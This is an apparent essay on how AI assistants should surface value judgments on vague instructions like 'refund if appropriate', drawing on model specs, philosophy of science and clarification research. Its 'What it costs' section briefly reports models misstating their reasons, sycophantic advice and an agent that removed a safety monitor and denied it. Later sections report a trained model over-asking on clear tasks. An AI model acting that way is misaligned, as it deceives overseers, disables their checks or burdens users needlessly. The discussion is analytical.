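The owner also has to answer for the refunds. A customer who got nothing for a late parcel in March will complain to the shop if they hear that another customer got a refund in April, and the owner can't explain the difference without knowing the rule. The blogger benjosaur, in *Does the human still make the decision?*, points out that holding a person accountable is easier than making sure they decide, since someone could say "I don't make the decisions but I'm happy to take the blame". An owner who never learns the courier rule likewise takes the blame for decisions they didn't make.

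Stating a judgment gives the owner a chance to decide what they will be blamed for, but only if they read the statement. An owner who skims past it has nominally approved the judgment, and an unhappy customer or the assistant's developer could later point to that approval. Köbis and colleagues' work on cheating suggests that some users would also rather not know, and a clear statement prevents them from using ignorance as an excuse.

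A third reason for an assistant to say which judgments it is making is to help people act on their own values. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering them, even with good intentions. They imagine someone who cares about a forest that a local project would clear. The person is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment, which then fails to express their position. The person has acted against their own values even though their views haven't changed.

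Refunds are a harder case because Sharma and colleagues count only deep guiding principles as values, not passing preferences. An owner who started the shop to treat people better than the big retailers do has a principle at stake in a refund decision about a late wedding present, while one who sells phone cases on the side may only have a budget to keep to. This reason for disclosing a judgment is therefore strong for some owners and weak for others, and the assistant usually can't tell which kind of owner it is working for. Sharma and colleagues add that small departures from a person's values compound, because people who act on values that aren't theirs end up in situations shaped by those values. For example, after a year of generous refunds, the shop may have customers who expect them.

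### What it costs

The owner may have written "if appropriate" to avoid thinking about couriers. People hire managers for this reason, and a manager who reported every decision would defeat the purpose. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't disempowering in itself. It becomes so when it leads people to false beliefs, to judgments that aren't authentically theirs or to actions that conflict with their values. They also allow that when users like conversations in which they hand over such judgments, this could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

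One reply is that telling the owner about a judgment is different from asking them to make it. The owner can ignore a sentence about couriers, and the assistant keeps its discretion. People also find it hard to defer on a question they don't know exists, and Sharma and colleagues are most worried about deference without informed consent. But telling still places some burden on the owner, because once they have read that the shop is paying for couriers' mistakes, doing nothing about it becomes a decision too.

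Notices also take time to read. If the assistant explained the refund, tone and length it chose for each of the forty replies, and each of those 120 explanations took five seconds to read, the owner would spend ten minutes reading them, which is enough time to write a refund policy. One sentence about a rule that covers six customers takes only five seconds, so this objection applies mainly to explaining decisions one by one.

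Frequent notices do more damage by teaching people to skip them. Most people now dismiss cookie banners without reading them. An owner who has learned that the assistant's notes are about tone will also skip the one about couriers, so notes about trivial choices make important ones less useful. The only good reply to this objection is to write fewer notes.

The assistant's explanation may also be false. Models in Betley and colleagues' tests presented choices as random when they had followed their own preferences. Pradhan and colleagues could read a model's position from its internal activity even when its advice followed the user's position almost perfectly. An assistant can also be wrong about its own actions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing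 so.

Suppose the assistant writes that it refunded the late deliveries because those customers were not at fault, when it actually based the refunds on how upset the customers sounded. The owner would then rely on a rule the assistant never followed, which may be worse than having no explanation.

The assistant can avoid most of this problem by stating its rule and leaving out its motive. If it says "I refunded every order that arrived late," the owner can check that against the forty replies without knowing how the model works internally. Courts likewise review an agency's stated explanation without trying to find out what officials privately thought.

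Checking isn't conclusive, because more than one rule can fit six refunds. If all six customers also wrote long, angry letters, "refund late orders" and "refund angry people" fit equally well, and the owner won't learn which rule the assistant followed until a polite customer has a late parcel. But if the owner answers "Yes, do that", the stated rule becomes an instruction, whatever the assistant's original reason was, and the owner can judge the next batch by it.

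### Every sentence involves a choice

"We're sorry your parcel was late, and we have refunded you" is a short reply, but writing it requires several decisions. The assistant chose to apologise, to do so before mentioning the refund, to write "late" rather than "delayed", and to leave out the courier's name. Nobody could list every decision in forty replies. Writing the list would also require decisions about what to include and how to describe it, so a complete account would need a second list to cover those decisions, then a third, without end.

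This regress objection defeats a duty to disclose every judgment, but not a duty to disclose the important ones, which is the kind of duty people normally accept. Surgeons explain the main risks of an operation without describing every stitch. Securities law in the United States requires companies to disclose "material" information, which roughly means information that a reasonable investor would consider important.

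Someone must then decide which judgments are important enough to mention, and that is one more unannounced value judgment. But the assistant doesn't have to make it afresh in every conversation. A developer, a business or a user can set the threshold in advance and publish it, and people can then argue about it without receiving a note each time. Applying a published threshold still takes judgment, as applying a refund policy does.

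OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for writing such guidance down. It argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, and that ambiguity does more harm as models grow more capable and act more on their own. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would be left with all the decisions.

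Disclosing only some judgments can mislead the owner. If the assistant mentions only the late couriers, the owner can reasonably infer, by Grice's maxim of quantity, that everything else was routine. But the assistant also refused refunds to the two customers who misread the size chart, and some owners would have granted them. An owner who received no note might have read the replies more suspiciously.

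### The same dispute about scientists

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can keep value judgments out of their work. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis.
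3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. People would rightly demand more evidence about the drug. According to decision theory, if wrongly selling a batch is 999 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, the seller should be at least 99.9% sure that it is safe. If it is only nine times as bad, 90% is enough.

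Richard Jeffrey disagreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists, as scientists, should only report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to the people who use it. His reason was that an error would harm some of those people more than others, so no scientist could work out a single measure of how serious it would be. For example, if a laboratory reports a probability of 95%, each user can decide whether that is high enough to act on.

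Rudner anticipated this answer in his 1953 paper. A scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. The evidence for that hypothesis is also incomplete, so the scientist still has to judge when it is good enough. Somebody has to decide when to stop checking and publish the figure, even if having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it, as a defender of Jeffrey can say.

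Heather Douglas found such judgments much earlier in the research. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours, because they classified borderline slides differently. A pathologist has to classify each slide before anyone can calculate a probability. An official who sees only the final figure can't tell how the borderline slides affected it.

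In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued for a limit on how scientists use values. A scientist may demand stronger evidence because a mistake would hurt people, which she called an indirect role for values. But values should not play a direct role in deciding what is true, so a scientist may not conclude that a chemical is safe because they would like it to be. She also wanted scientists to make these judgments explicit so that the public could examine them.

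Jeffrey's division of labour suits an assistant that only advises. It can list the twelve borderline complaints with the facts of each and let the owner decide. An agent that sends the replies can't do this, because it has to either refund each customer or not, and reporting that a refund is 70% likely to be appropriate doesn't settle which. The assistant could instead report that the shop will pay twenty-two refunds if it pays only for its own mistakes and twenty-eight if it also refunds customers for courier delays, and let the owner make the value judgment.

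Douglas's slides show the limits of this solution. Before reporting the two totals, the assistant had to choose which two standards to compare and decide which complaints were borderline. benjosaur makes a similar point about government consultations, which can draw a very large number of public responses. Even if AI labels the responses by theme and officials make the policy decision, deciding which themes matter most is a value judgment that discards information and affects which policies look reasonable to the officials. Reporting alternatives therefore reduces the assistant's influence on the owner's decision but does not remove it.

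Douglas's limit on values applies to how the assistant establishes the facts behind a refund, but not to the decision to pay it. Paying a refund is an action, so somebody's values have to count directly as reasons for or against it. But if the assistant records a parcel as late because it sympathises with the customer, it hides a value judgment in the delivery records, where the owner would never look for one. Even an honest note about the refund rule would not reveal that judgment.

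### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI has had a rule about stating assumptions since at least February 2025. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among that version's guidelines, which are the weakest of OpenAI's rules and can be set aside because of hints in the context. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) warned that a model told to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files. OpenAI wanted the model to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions "as appropriate", which left the model to decide when a judgment was worth raising.

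OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how to do both. OpenAI thinks a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in situations they didn't foresee, but a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants takes the decision away from them. The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, such as that they might regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

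Taken strictly, that last sentence would forbid the assistant from guessing the owner's view on couriers without saying so, even if it guessed correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to intend this for every unstated detail, since it also expects agents to fill in details on their own.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade outlet KIberblick, describes a more specific rule: when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. The rule belongs to a section on memories, files and earlier conversations, so it applies most clearly if the assistant works out a refund policy from the owner's old emails.

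OpenAI's example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. This case is easy because changed bank details are a common sign of fraud, and nearly every user would want to be asked. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so help little with difficult cases. A late courier is a difficult case because the owner's wishes are unclear, but each refund is small and no fraud is involved.

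Users can also explicitly override some of this, because the October revision moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference. The change does suit an owner who wants to hand over discretion, since they can tell the agent not to report small refunds.

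Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, Anthropic suggested that Claude find a way to ask someone, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It advised more caution before destructive actions.

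In the refund task, OpenAI's rule would give the assistant a reason to speak up if something was unclear, sensitive or expensive. Anthropic's advice is more about how to proceed, so an assistant following it might send the thirty-four easy replies and hold the other six with a note. Neither passage specifies how unclear or expensive a judgment must be before the assistant should tell the user about it. Both passages also apply better when the assistant is guessing the owner's standard than when it is choosing one for an owner who has none, because it can state an assumption about the owner's standard, or attend to an unstated one, only if that standard exists.

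Disclosure is more complicated when a business puts "refund if appropriate" into a chatbot's standing instructions. OpenAI extends its approach to developers' instructions, but the person who wrote the phrase isn't in the conversation to read an assumption or answer a question. If the chatbot tells the customer that the business has left the matter to its judgment, the customer may start to haggle. If it tells only the business, the customer, who has the most at stake, learns nothing. The chatbot would probably serve both by telling the customer which rule it applied and telling the business that it had to choose one.

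These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

### Which judgments deserve a mention

The assistant should first ask whether reasonable users would disagree about the judgment, because a note is wasted if no user would have decided differently. If they would disagree, it should ask how much the judgment matters, including to people outside the conversation. A $30 refund may matter little to a business owner but a great deal to the customer.

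Whether the user can undo the result mainly affects when the assistant should mention a judgment. If they can, the assistant can act first and mention it afterwards. Otherwise, it has to mention the judgment before acting, because the user won't be able to change the result later.

Surprise matters because people don't look for rules they don't know about. An owner expects the assistant to choose a tone and will notice a bad one while skimming, but may not know that the shop now pays for couriers' mistakes. OpenAI includes two of these considerations in its guidance on side effects, where it asks models to minimise irreversible actions and reduce bad surprises while balancing this against finishing the task quickly.

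The table applies all four questions to the forty complaints.

| Judgment | Would reasonable owners differ? | What is at stake? | Can the owner undo it? | Would the owner be surprised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the eighteen customers with broken goods | Hardly ever | Eighteen refunds | Not easily | No |
| Refund the six with late couriers | Yes | Six refunds, and more every week | Not easily | Probably |
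| Refuse the two who misread the size chart | Sometimes | Two refunds | Yes, by paying later | Probably not |
| Apologise most warmly to the angriest customer | Yes | Very little | No | No |

The broken goods involve the most money, but the assistant needn't mention them because almost every owner would pay. Owners would disagree about the warmest apology, but little depends on it. The late couriers clearly warrant a note, which should come before the replies go out. The size chart is a closer call. The assistant could reasonably leave it out if there were nothing else to mention, but once it has mentioned the couriers, a few more words would stop the owner from inferring that nothing else was open to dispute.

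The head teacher's survey is a clearer case. Reasonable head teachers would disagree about whether "main" means most common or most serious, a child's safety may depend on the choice, and she can't correct an omission she doesn't know about. The assistant should tell her that it ranked concerns by how often parents raised them and left out two reports of bullying.

It is tempting to turn the test into a calculation, like the one for asking before deleting a file. Let *d* be the chance that the user would change the standard if they knew about it, *G* what they would gain by changing it, and *r* the cost of reading the note. The assistant should then mention the judgment when

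*d* × *G* > *r*.

If the owner's time is worth $20 an hour, reading for five seconds costs just under three cents. With $180 at stake, the note would be worthwhile even if only one owner in 6,000 would change the rule. By this calculation the assistant should mention almost everything, because *r* covers only reading time, not the harm each note does to the next. Since that harm is hard to measure and falls on all the notes together, the assistant would do better to rank its judgments by *d* × *G* and mention the top one or two than to test each judgment separately.

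The assistant still has to estimate *d*, and its estimate may be poor in the cases that matter. If its training has made refunds for late parcels seem obviously right, it will assume that every reasonable owner agrees, so it won't mention them. The owner can't tell whether the assistant left out a judgment or had none to report. Developers could reduce the problem by asking shop owners which refund decisions they disagree about, instead of relying on the model's estimate of what is normal.

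## How can an assistant surface a judgment without asking about everything?

An assistant has at least five ways to tell the shop owner, without asking forty questions, that some refunds depend on a rule nobody has chosen.

| Method | What the assistant does with the forty complaints |
|---|---|
| Ask for the standard first | Reads the complaints, then asks, "Should customers get a refund if the courier was late but the shop did nothing wrong?" |
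| Propose a rule for approval | Writes, "I could refund everyone who lost out through no fault of their own, which means 28 refunds, or only pay for the shop's mistakes, which means 22. I suggest the first. Is that all right?" |
| Do the clear cases and return the rest | Sends twenty-eight replies and leaves twelve as drafts, grouped by the question they raise |
| Act and report the standard used | Sends all forty and adds, "I refunded the six customers whose couriers were late." |
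| Keep a record for later review | Sends all forty and logs the rule behind each decision, for the owner to check at the end of the month |

Asking for the standard first makes sense when the owner already has one and is available to answer, especially if the work would take a long time to redo. The assistant should read the complaints before it asks. If it only asks "What do you consider appropriate?", the owner has to work out the whole problem and may not know that late couriers are the difficult part.

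An owner who has never thought about couriers will probably find it easier to judge a proposed rule and its downside than to come up with a rule. The assistant could list both rules without recommending either, to avoid swaying the owner.

Returning the unclear cases to the user works when each case can be decided separately and a day's delay does little harm. It wouldn't have helped the head teacher with the parent survey, because an assistant can't rank half of the concerns and leave the rest for later. The assistant also decides which cases are clear, so it may never put the late-courier cases in the drafts folder.

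Acting first and reporting afterward suits choices that have minor consequences or that the user can undo, and it means work can continue while the user is away. The report comes too late for this week's refunds, but the owner can correct the rule before the next batch arrives.

A record of the assistant's judgments is most useful to a business whose chatbot answers thousands of customers. Each entry should give the fact the assistant relied on, the rule it applied, and whether another plausible rule would have changed the result. The owner can then find the six courier refunds without rereading forty replies. The record only helps if someone reads it, so the business should choose a person to review it and set a date.

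Programmers who use coding agents already mix such methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Some set limits in advance, some watched the agent work and some reviewed the result afterwards. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of a mistake. The shop's assistant could propose a rule for couriers, return the two complaints about the size chart and log everything else.

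### When is a question worth its cost?

The calculation for deleting files also works for refunds. If *d* is the chance that the owner would disagree with what the assistant is about to do, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of asking, the assistant should ask when

*d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $60 in money and goodwill, and a question costs $5 in the owner's time and the delay to the reply. Asking is then worthwhile when the chance that the owner would disagree is above one in twelve. Suppose also that the owner would disagree with 30% of the assistant's decisions on the twelve borderline complaints and 2% of those on the other twenty-eight. If the assistant asks nothing, its mistakes will cost an average of $216 on the borderline complaints (12 × 0.30 × $60) and $33.60 on the rest (28 × 0.02 × $60).

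Suppose that asking about a case always settles that case, and that asking one question about the rule removes 80% of the disagreement on the borderline cases.

| What the assistant asks about | Cost of asking | Cost of mistakes avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty complaints | $200 | $249.60 | $49.60 |
| The twelve borderline complaints | $60 | $216.00 | $156.00 |
| The rule | $5 | $172.80 | $167.80 |

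Asking about a clear case wastes money, because a $5 question prevents an expected loss of only $1.20. Asking one question about the rule is better than asking twelve about cases because it costs $55 less, and that saving is larger than the expected loss from the remaining disagreement.

That remaining disagreement may be concentrated in a few complaints. For example, a rule about couriers doesn't help with the two customers who misread the size chart. If all the remaining disagreement concerned those two, the assistant could ask about both for another $10 and avoid another $43.20 in mistakes. The total saving would then be $201, more than in any row of the table.

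This approach goes back to research on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which the person and the program can each take the lead. Eric Horvitz, then at Microsoft Research, listed a dozen design principles for them in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* quotes two of these, that designers should consider "uncertainty about a user's goals" and use "dialog to resolve key uncertainties" while weighing the burden of asking. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read incoming emails and estimated how likely the user was to want help scheduling a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, acted when it was high and asked when it was in between.

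With the figures above, the shop's assistant should pay a refund without asking if it puts the chance that the owner would pay at 92% or more, refuse without asking if it puts the chance at 8% or less, and ask otherwise. It should therefore pay the eighteen customers with broken goods and refuse the ten who already have their money, without asking about either group.

The ranking changes with the assumptions. The next table gives the net saving when one of them is different.

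| Changed assumption | Ask about all forty | Ask about the twelve | Ask about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $49.60 | $156.00 | $167.80 |
| A question costs $1 | $209.60 | $204.00 | $171.80 |
| A question costs $20 | −$550.40 | −$24.00 | $152.80 |
| A wrong decision costs $15 | −$137.60 | −$6.00 | $38.20 |
| The rule removes only half of the borderline disagreement | $49.60 | $156.00 | $103.00 |

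One question about the rule is still worthwhile when questions are expensive or mistakes are cheap. It saves more than twelve questions about individual cases only if it removes about three quarters of the borderline disagreement. But the answer also applies to later batches. Over four similar weeks, it would save $686.20, compared with $624 for asking about twelve cases every week.

The assistant has to estimate all of these numbers. Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that the decision to ask depends on how much the user values speed over care, and on whether the request has one dominant interpretation. An assistant can easily misjudge both. If it estimates the chance of disagreement on a borderline refund at 5% when it is actually 30%, it will expect a $5 question to save only $3 and won't ask.

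The $1 row is the most awkward. At $20 an hour, $1 buys three minutes, which is plenty of time to approve or refuse one refund. At that price, the formula has the assistant ask about every complaint, which few owners would tolerate. Like the formula for notes about judgments, it leaves out the harm that each question does to the next.

### How people answer when an assistant keeps asking

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because many of them ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reader would also approve 97% of prompts if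 97% of the commands were harmless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session about five in six testers did not refuse the command.

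Suppose the shop owner, faced with forty questions, thought about only one in five and approved whatever the assistant proposed for the rest. Even at $1 a question, asking about every complaint would then save only $9.92. Asking one question about the rule would still save $171.80 if the owner gave it proper thought.

People seem to look harder at some questions than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan is like a proposed refund rule because one answer shapes a lot of work. A plan also contains more to object to, so closer attention probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

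The wording of the prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A prompt like "Refund $30 to a customer whose courier was late?" tells the owner more about what they are agreeing to than "Approve reply 17?" does.

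In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only the actions an automatic reviewer passed on to them. A third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

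The group that set rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided everything and 54% for the group with the automatic reviewer. The difference between the rules group and the reviewer group was not statistically reliable. The rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time.

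Yan can't say why this group approved so much. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which would leave more permissive people to answer. That doesn't fully explain the approvals, because the group blocked less even when automatic refusals were counted. Some approvals may also have been sensible. All 31 people in this group who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and no real money was at stake.

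The finding still matters for refunds, because the instruction "ask me about unusual cases" postpones choosing a standard. Yan suggests that a system could notice repeated approvals and offer the user a narrower rule to confirm, such as allowing all messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect only fatigue, not a stable preference. If the owner clicks "yes" on ten courier refunds, the assistant should ask whether they want a rule before adopting one. It should be equally careful with refusals, because an owner who rejects one courier refund may object to refunding that customer or to courier refunds in general.

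Commercial products give users little help with this. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five well-known agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

Nearly all of this research concerns permission questions, which a user can answer with one click. A clarifying question such as "Should a late courier count?" requires more thought. A proposed rule falls between the two, since the owner can approve it without reading it. Offering two rules with the drawbacks of each, and no "OK" button, would make it harder to answer without thinking.

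### Training models to ask better questions

Developers can also train models to choose their questions well. *Learning to Clarify* starts from the idea that a question is worth only as much as its answer improves the result:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result without it.

If someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, the assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

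To train a model on this principle, the researchers needed requests with known gaps. They took long, detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between one and fifteen of them, and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. This produced 479 requests, of which 290 were for training. The training then repeated these steps:

1. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, reads the short request and asks one question for each hidden detail.
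2. A simulated user, which is another model with access to the full description, answers each question but volunteers nothing.
3. The assistant writes a full description of the picture.
4. A third model checks what share of the hidden details the description contains, and that share is the reward.
5. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforces the attempts that beat the average.

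With patient simulated users, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% for the untrained one. When neither could ask questions, they recovered about 14% and 15%, so training had improved the model's questions, not its guesses. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details.

The researchers then tested the model with 76 people, each of whom tried to reproduce six photographs. The trained and untrained versions both kept asking questions until the person chose to stop or had answered fifteen. People answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one, and finished in about seven minutes instead of nine. Their descriptions also moved about twice as far towards the target with the trained model (0.035 against 0.018 on a measure of similarity). But its questions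 were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more overall. Counting questions therefore understates how much work each one takes.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a test that adapts existing exam questions in medicine, mathematics, science and reasoning. A model removes details that the answer depends on, or makes them vague, and lists what is missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The test has 400 such questions and another 400 that contain confident false claims.

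Zhao and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on similar questions, using a fixed scale of rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the final turn | −2.0 |
| Asks a question that covers nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Gives a correct final answer | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
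| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Accuracy on the questions with missing details rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, above the 56.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2025. The model obtained every missing detail before 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4%. The same judge model scored both the training and the test, which may have inflated the results.

The trained model also asked too often. On a separate set of assistant tasks, it asked questions on 94.1% of the vague ones, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. Judging by the percentages, this set probably had only about eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some drop was likely, because the reward scale penalizes every early answer and the training requests all had something wrong with them. A shop's AI assistant trained this way might well ask whether to refund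 the customers with broken goods.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, steer an existing model without retraining it. Their agent lists the actions that might fit a request and marks the fields it can't fill in, such as a date or a phone number. It is less confident in an action when the blank fields could take more values. The agent scores each question by how much it would raise confidence in the best action, minus a penalty for asking about the same field twice. When no question scores more than a tenth of its current confidence, it stops asking and acts. If a user wants to call "Alex from work" and only one of two Alexes has a work number, the agent calls that number without asking.

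On unclear requests with GPT-4o, this method averaged 1.39 questions per task, compared with 2.68 for an ordinary agent that could ask questions. It got 59.7% of the actions fully right, compared with 42.9% for the ordinary agent. It still averaged about one question per task when the request was complete.

Suri and colleagues also used the agent's certainty as a training reward, which favours confident actions when the request is clear and questions when it isn't. On When2Call, which tests whether a model correctly chooses whether to act, ask, answer or decline, this reward raised a small model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary reward. These figures come from the best of three training runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* takes a similar approach and rewards questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal.

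The three main methods would help most with missing facts. In each, the simulated user already knows the answer, and even the people in the photograph study had the target in front of them. An owner with no view on couriers has no ready answer to give. Under the method of Suri and colleagues, once the assistant has filled in the customer's name and an amount of $30, the refund has no blank fields, so the agent would treat it as certain and pay it without asking whether the customer should get a refund at all. The method's formula also gives no extra weight to more harmful mistakes, so a misdirected text message counts as much as a deleted archive.

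### What to write instead of "if appropriate"

Users and businesses can avoid much of the problem by replacing "if appropriate" with a condition, a limit and a rule for doubtful cases. The owner originally wrote, "Reply to these forty complaints and offer a refund if appropriate." A better version might be:

> Reply to these forty complaints. Refund the price of the order if we sent a broken or wrong item, or if the parcel came more than five days late. Don't refund anything twice, and don't promise more than $50 to one customer or $900 in total. If a complaint fits none of these rules, or the customer gives a reason the rules don't cover, draft a reply but don't send it. List those complaints for me with one line on each.

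The condition covers the eighteen broken items, the four wrong colours and any delivery more than five days late. The limit keeps a mistake from becoming expensive. The last two sentences send the size-chart complaints and the parcel that came one day late for a wedding back to the owner. The assistant still has to use judgment to recognise a reason that the rules don't cover, but that judgment now leads to a draft instead of a payment.

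A business can put the same three parts into a chatbot's standing instructions, but the chatbot can't leave drafts for an absent owner. The instructions should instead specify who handles doubtful cases and what to tell the customer in the meantime, such as that a member of staff will reply by the next day. Pochampally's tests of agents showed that models follow such rules well when the rules depend on facts.

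The rewritten request has about eighty words instead of eleven, and the owner had to think about couriers to write it. Each further detail would help less. *Learning to Clarify* compares a request that leaves nothing out to a map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, drawn as large as the empire it describes. People also can't foresee everything that matters. In the paper's photograph study, participants wrote first requests with a median of 74 words while looking at the picture, and questions still brought out details they had missed.

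Extra rules can do harm too. Yang and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well as the list of requirements grew. A firm rule can also give the wrong result in a case its author didn't foresee. If the owner had written "refund only if the parcel is more than five days late" and nothing about doubtful cases, the customer with the late wedding present would have been refused a refund.

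The owner will write better rules after seeing some complaints. Yan's participants had to set their rules without knowing what the agent would do, which may be why they so often chose "ask". The assistant could sort the first batch into groups, and the owner could then decide how to handle each group and turn those decisions into standing instructions for the following weeks. For a single batch of five complaints, reading the drafts would be quicker than writing rules.
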